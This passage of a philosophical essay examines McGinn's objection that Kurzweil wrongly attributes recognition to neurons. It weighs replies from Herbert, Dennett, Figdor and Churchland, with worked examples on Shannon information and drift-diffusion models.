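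McGinn warned that homunculus language can hide this need by creating, in words McCray quotes, "the illusion that one is nearer to accounting for the mind" than one is. A passage in Kurzweil's chapter supports his warning. Kurzweil writes that after "APPL" the cortex is "thinking" of an E, putting the word in quotation marks, and adds that we will think of the E too if this activity "has our attention". He thus separates what the cortex does from what the person does, much as McGinn would. But he makes the difference depend on attention, and he doesn't explain in terms of recognizers what it is for a person to attend to something.

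In the other passage, Kurzweil attributes the "apparent lushness of human experience" to hundreds of millions of recognizers "considering their inputs" at the same time. This sounds like an explanation because considering is a mental act, and millions of such acts at once might well amount to a rich experience. Without the mental term, the claim is that hundreds of millions of groups of cells receive electrical signals at the same time. That may be true, and it may even be why experience is rich, but the reworded claim gives no reason to think so.

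## Who answered McGinn, and do the answers succeed?

Joe Herbert, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at Cambridge, replied to McGinn in the May 23, 2013 issue of The New York Review of Books. He called the review "devastating" and added his own criticism, that Kurzweil had confused analogues with homologues. Biologists call two structures analogues if they do the same job, like the wings of a bat and a butterfly, and homologues if they share an origin, like a bat's wing and a human arm. Herbert wrote that computers and brains may both recognize patterns, but they do it differently. Kurzweil does not appear to have answered the review.

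Herbert disagreed with McGinn about neurons. Neuroscientists cannot yet say what happens in the brain when someone feels hungry or recognizes a friend, but they know that such states depend on patterns of neural activity. Herbert concluded that assemblies of neurons do recognize, read and understand. He said this was not homunculus talk but acceptance of the simple fact that "the brain generates the mind, as wings enable flight".

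McGinn replied that the comparison with wings supported his view, because wings enable a bird to fly but only the bird flies. This reply restates his original argument that something can enable an act without performing it.

Herbert had a better argument, which McGinn did not answer directly. He wrote that the brain can read and understand because it "is the 'person.'" If so, the brain recognizes whatever the person recognizes, and the comparison with wings fails, since a wing is not the bird. Someone who loses an arm is still the same person, but it is hard to say what would be left of a person without a brain. However, a person can be six feet tall and no brain is, so the two are not simply the same thing. Even if they were, only the whole brain would recognize words. Herbert said that assemblies of neurons recognize them, and Kurzweil says the same of groups of 100 neurons, but no such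 group is a person.

### Polish, tree rings and telephones

Herbert also rejected McGinn's comparison of the brain to the liver and the heart. He said the brain's main function is to receive and process information. Nerve cells send one another electrical and chemical signals, and the exact form of a signal determines how the next cell responds. In a passage that Piippo reprinted, McGinn had called it "simply false" that one neuron literally sends a signal to another. Herbert and McGinn agree about what the cells do, but disagree about whether it counts as signaling.

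Herbert gave the example of overhearing a conversation in Polish. He would not understand a word, but he thought the speech would still be information. McGinn answered that it is information only because someone else can understand it, and that "all information is information—to some conscious agent."

Polish was a poor example for Herbert's purpose, because its words mean what they do only through the way its speakers use them. Tree rings would have been a better example. In dry country, trees grow wider rings in wet years, and they did so before people existed to count them. McGinn would have to say that the rings held no information until somebody could read them, which is only one way to use the word "information".

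McGinn also conceded that there is nothing wrong with describing the brain as involved in information processing, as long as people recognize that such talk is derivative. In his view, it is acceptable for the brain, as for the telephone system, only because both are connected to people who consciously have information. This fits badly with the stricter rule in the same reply, which allows mental words as shorthand only for neural activity that accompanies a mental act. The stricter rule forbids saying that the cells for an unnoticed crossbar process information, but the looser one permits it, because those cells are connected to someone who is consciously reading. McGinn may have meant the looser rule for the brain as a whole and the stricter one for particular neurons. Either way, the textbooks he criticized could keep much of their language by calling it derivative.

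Herbert, the correspondent whom McGinn corrected about Wittgenstein, accused him of separating the mind from the brain, and blamed the traditional boundary between psychology and neuroscience. The French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, whose book McGinn reviewed that July, took this objection further in The New York Review of Books. He avoided even the word "correlate" because he thought it presupposed dualism, the view that mind and brain are two different things. McGinn answered that water is correlated with H2O even though water is H2O.

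By the same reasoning, the neural correlate of a thought might simply be the thought, but it still would not follow that neurons think. A waltz may be nothing more than certain movements of two bodies, yet it is the couple who dance, not the movements. McGinn's objection to Kurzweil therefore doesn't depend on dualism.

### Kurzweil's own words about neurons

Kurzweil had written something close to McGinn's view 14 years earlier. In his 1999 letter to The New York Review of Books about the Chinese Room, he argued that the man is only a small part of the system and compared the system to himself: "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." He added that vast patterns of connections and chemical strengths in his brain represent his understanding.

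McGinn could accept the sentence about neurons, because its subject is a person and it says that neurons don't understand. (This is an inference from the two men's texts. Neither seems to have made the comparison himself.) They differ about the brain as a whole. Kurzweil locates understanding in the brain's overall pattern, while McGinn holds that even the whole brain only enables a person to understand.

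In his longer answer to Searle, Kurzweil objected that Searle's argument "implies that the human brain has no understanding" (excerpted in *RE*, an email; Angelica, 2001). Kurzweil thought this consequence absurd enough to discredit the argument. But McGinn accepts it, because he believes that people, rather than their brains, understand English.

The 1999 sentence does not strictly contradict *How to Create a Mind*. A recognizer is a group of neurons, not a single one, and responding to a crossbar takes far less than understanding English. Kurzweil could hold that small groups recognize letters while only the whole brain understands language. But he also describes recognizers in the book as seeing, considering and shouting, which sounds much more like understanding than responding to a line. The 1999 letter is a good reason to read those verbs as figures of speech, but a weaker reason to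 read "recognize" that way, because he seems to mean it literally.

Searle replied to Kurzweil that the man in the room does not understand Chinese because he has no way to get from the symbols to what they mean, and that the whole computer has no way either. He argues that billions of extra notes only add more symbols. He does not just infer from part to whole, which would be as weak as arguing that brains cannot understand because single neurons cannot. Kurzweil needed to explain how the larger pattern comes to mean something, but in his letter he only asserts that the understanding is there.

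Searle and Kurzweil also argued over what it would take to copy a mind. Searle had remarked that a computer simulation of a stomach could not digest a pizza. Kurzweil answered that a properly designed artificial stomach could, and that he was likewise proposing a "functionally equivalent" brain, not a mere simulation. Searle had no objection in principle to an artificial brain made of something other than neurons, provided it had the power to cause consciousness. But he thought "functionally equivalent" was ambiguous. His pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him in giving answers to sums, but not in having conscious thoughts while working them out. The word "recognize" has the same ambiguity in Kurzweil's later book. A recognizer may respond differently to an E and an F, as a reader does, without seeing either letter.

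### Information that nobody reads

Herbert thought that a signal between nerve cells is information even if no scientist can decode it. The mathematician Claude Shannon's definition of information, which is standard in engineering, supports him. Under this definition, information is the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose that an animal sees one letter on each trial of an experiment. The letter is an A on half of the trials. A certain cell in the animal's brain fires on 90 percent of the A trials and on 10 percent of the others. Before anyone checks the cell, the uncertainty about whether the letter is an A is exactly 1 bit. If the cell fires, the chance of an A rises to 0.9, and if it stays silent, the chance falls to 0.1. The uncertainty that remains is the same in both cases:

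−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The cell therefore carries 1 − 0.47 ≈ 0.53 bits about whether the letter is an A.

The cell carries information about the letter whether or not anyone looks. If the experimenter went home and left the equipment running, the two would still vary together. Somebody has to choose which variables to compare, but that choice does not create the relation between them. The amount of information also depends on how often an A appears. If it appeared on only 10 percent of trials, the same cell would carry about 0.21 bits. But that frequency is a fact about the cell's surroundings, not about an observer. McGinn's statement that all information is information to some conscious agent is therefore false of Shannon information, and Herbert is right that cells can carry information nobody has decoded.

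However, Shannon information is not enough for meaning. A cell with the opposite pattern, firing on 10 percent of the A trials and 90 percent of the others, would also carry 0.53 bits. The measure is also symmetrical, so the letter carries 0.53 bits about the cell, but nobody thinks the letter recognizes the cell. If every A were red and every other letter black, the cell would carry as much information about the color as about the letter, and the amount of information would not determine which of them the firing was about. Nor does the measure account for mistakes. A reader who takes an F for an A is wrong, but when the cell fires at an F, this only weakens the correlation.

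When Christof Koch and the psychiatrist Giulio Tononi defended their theory of consciousness against Searle in The New York Review of Books in 2013, they proposed a quantity called integrated information instead of relying on Shannon's measure. It counts differences that matter to the system itself, not to an observer. Searle objected that by their theory even a photodiode, a simple light sensor, has one bit of consciousness, although by itself it "knows nothing". He added that even if they could define information without reference to an observer, they would still have to explain why a system that has it should feel anything.

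McGinn, who praised Searle's views on information the following year, would probably respond to the 0.53-bit figure in the same way. He could grant that the bits exist without an observer and still ask why a cell that carries them should recognize anything. The figure shows that the cell is useful for telling an A from other letters, but not that the cell itself tells them apart.

### Dennett's simpler and simpler agents

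Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, quote Dennett's original 1970s defense of ever simpler homunculi, which follows how AI programmers worked at the time. A programmer who wants a computer to answer questions in English first divides the job among homunculi, which are subsystems that remember, evaluate or oversee. The programmer then divides each one into several less clever homunculi, and repeats this until the last ones need only pick the larger of two numbers when told to, so a machine can replace them.

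In *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*, Dennett (2007) replied to Bennett and Hacker's charge that scientists wrongly describe parts of the brain as if they were whole people. He agreed that crediting brain parts with fully fledged belief would be a fallacy, but said scientists credit them only with "an attenuated sort of belief", without the usual implications about responsibility and comprehension. Better Movement's *Does The Brain Think?* quotes the main passage of his reply.

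McGinn would probably say that this concedes his point. If the parts comprehend nothing, they do not recognize an E in the way a reader does, and their attenuated recognition may be only firing above a threshold. He would not accept that a large team of such parts does any better. In a 2014 exchange with the philosopher Patricia Churchland in The New York Review of Books, he called it "factually false" to describe even groups of neurons as making decisions. Dennett's method is a good defense against the charge of circularity, because the explanation ends in mechanism, but it does not make the mental words literally true of the parts along the way.

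Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, denies that the method ends in mechanism. Dennett says his simplest homunculi only have to answer yes or no, and Nizami objects that answering yes or no is making a decision, which is something whole people do. But the objection depends on Dennett's wording. An electrical relay closes when the current through it is strong enough, and engineers can fully describe this without saying that the relay answers anything.

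In *Competition in the brain* (2008), Dennett himself said he had changed his mind about part of his scheme for handling the homunculus, the little man in the head. In a passage reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *Neuronal marketplace* (2008), he said he had stopped dividing the homunculi "at least one step too early". He now thought that brain cells competed for energy and raw materials rather than passively carrying out tasks. By 2017 he placed the mindless bottom level among the proteins inside the neuron.

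Gessell and De Brigard support this picture with findings that neurons are more than simple switches. For example, neurons can release chemicals into the space around them that affect whole circuits, and one neuron may carry signals about several stimuli at once. They conclude that dividing a person's abilities from the top down may produce levels that don't match those biologists find by starting from neurons. These points don't help Kurzweil much, because competing for energy does not amount to recognizing an E, and the more complicated neurons turn out to be, the less they resemble the parts of a recognizer with a few weights and a threshold.

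### Figdor's literal reading

Carrie Figdor, the philosopher who wrote *The fallacy of the homuncular fallacy*, sees no need for Dennett's attenuated sense. She argues that when scientists write that neurons predict or prefer something, they mean it literally, and the verbs refer to the same capacities as they do in people. She said in a talk that antibodies literally recognize antigens, the molecules they bind to (University of Pittsburgh, 2014), and "recognize" is the verb McGinn refuses to apply to neurons. But in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor claims only that such statements are literal and so can be true or false, not that they are true. Someone could accept her view of the language and still agree with McGinn that neurons recognize nothing.

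Her work does weaken McGinn's comparison with wings, because wholes and parts sometimes do the same thing. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and a planet rotates partly because the nuclei of its atoms rotate. The fact that wings do not fly therefore does not show that parts in general cannot do what wholes do, and McGinn still needs his premise that only conscious subjects recognize things.

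Figdor thinks mathematical models can show which things have a mental capacity, much as the equations of angular momentum show which things rotate. Her main example is the drift-diffusion model of decisions, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. For example, someone has to say whether an unclear picture shows a house or a face. In the model, evidence for the two answers builds up until one is far enough ahead, and the person gives that answer.

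In a simplified version with invented numbers, each glimpse of the picture adds one point to the right answer with probability 0.6 or to the wrong answer with probability 0.4. Someone who answers as soon as either is one point ahead takes a single glimpse and is right 60 percent of the time. Someone who waits for a three-point lead is right 77 percent of the time but needs about eight glimpses on average. The model thus reproduces the way people trade speed for accuracy.

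Researchers have since used the drift-diffusion model to study decisions in fruit flies. Others have used related models, based on how animals learn to predict rewards, to simulate the activity of neurons. Figdor argues that when such a model fits, scientists have evidence of a mental capacity, regardless of how much the thing resembles a human being.

However, equations can fit things that have no such capacity. The arithmetic of the picture example also describes a gambler who wins a dollar with probability 0.6, loses one with probability 0.4, and stops when three dollars ahead or behind. The money in the gambler's purse follows the model exactly, but the purse doesn't make a decision. Figdor could reply that the model shows a decision only when the quantity that builds up is evidence about something. She would then have to show that a neuron's activity is evidence for the neuron, and doesn't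 just vary with the letter, as in the case of the 0.53 bits. She grants that a model's success in a new domain doesn't guarantee that the words used to interpret it keep their old meaning.

Figdor's critics suggest other readings of the scientists' verbs. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Pieces of Mind* says that she reaches the literal reading by ruling out three others, on which the verbs are nonsense, metaphor or technical terms. It adds that she leaves out another possibility, that the capacities of nonhuman things are similar to human ones without being the same or inferior. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) argues that most of these uses only extend senses the words already had, possibly behaviorist ones. In a behaviorist sense, recognizing a thing might just mean responding to it differently from other things, which neurons, antibodies and supermarket scanners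 all do.

Churchland told McGinn in their New York Review of Books exchange that language changes along with science. "Atom" once meant something that could not be split, and people kept the word after physicists split atoms. McGinn replied only that his point was about facts, not words. He could have added that physicists learned something new about the things they already called atoms. For "recognize" to change in the same way, scientists would have to discover that neurons do what readers do and explain where the reader's awareness comes in. Scientists could instead widen the word to cover any selective response. Kurzweil's recognizers would then recognize letters by definition, but this would not help his theory explain how a reader sees a letter.
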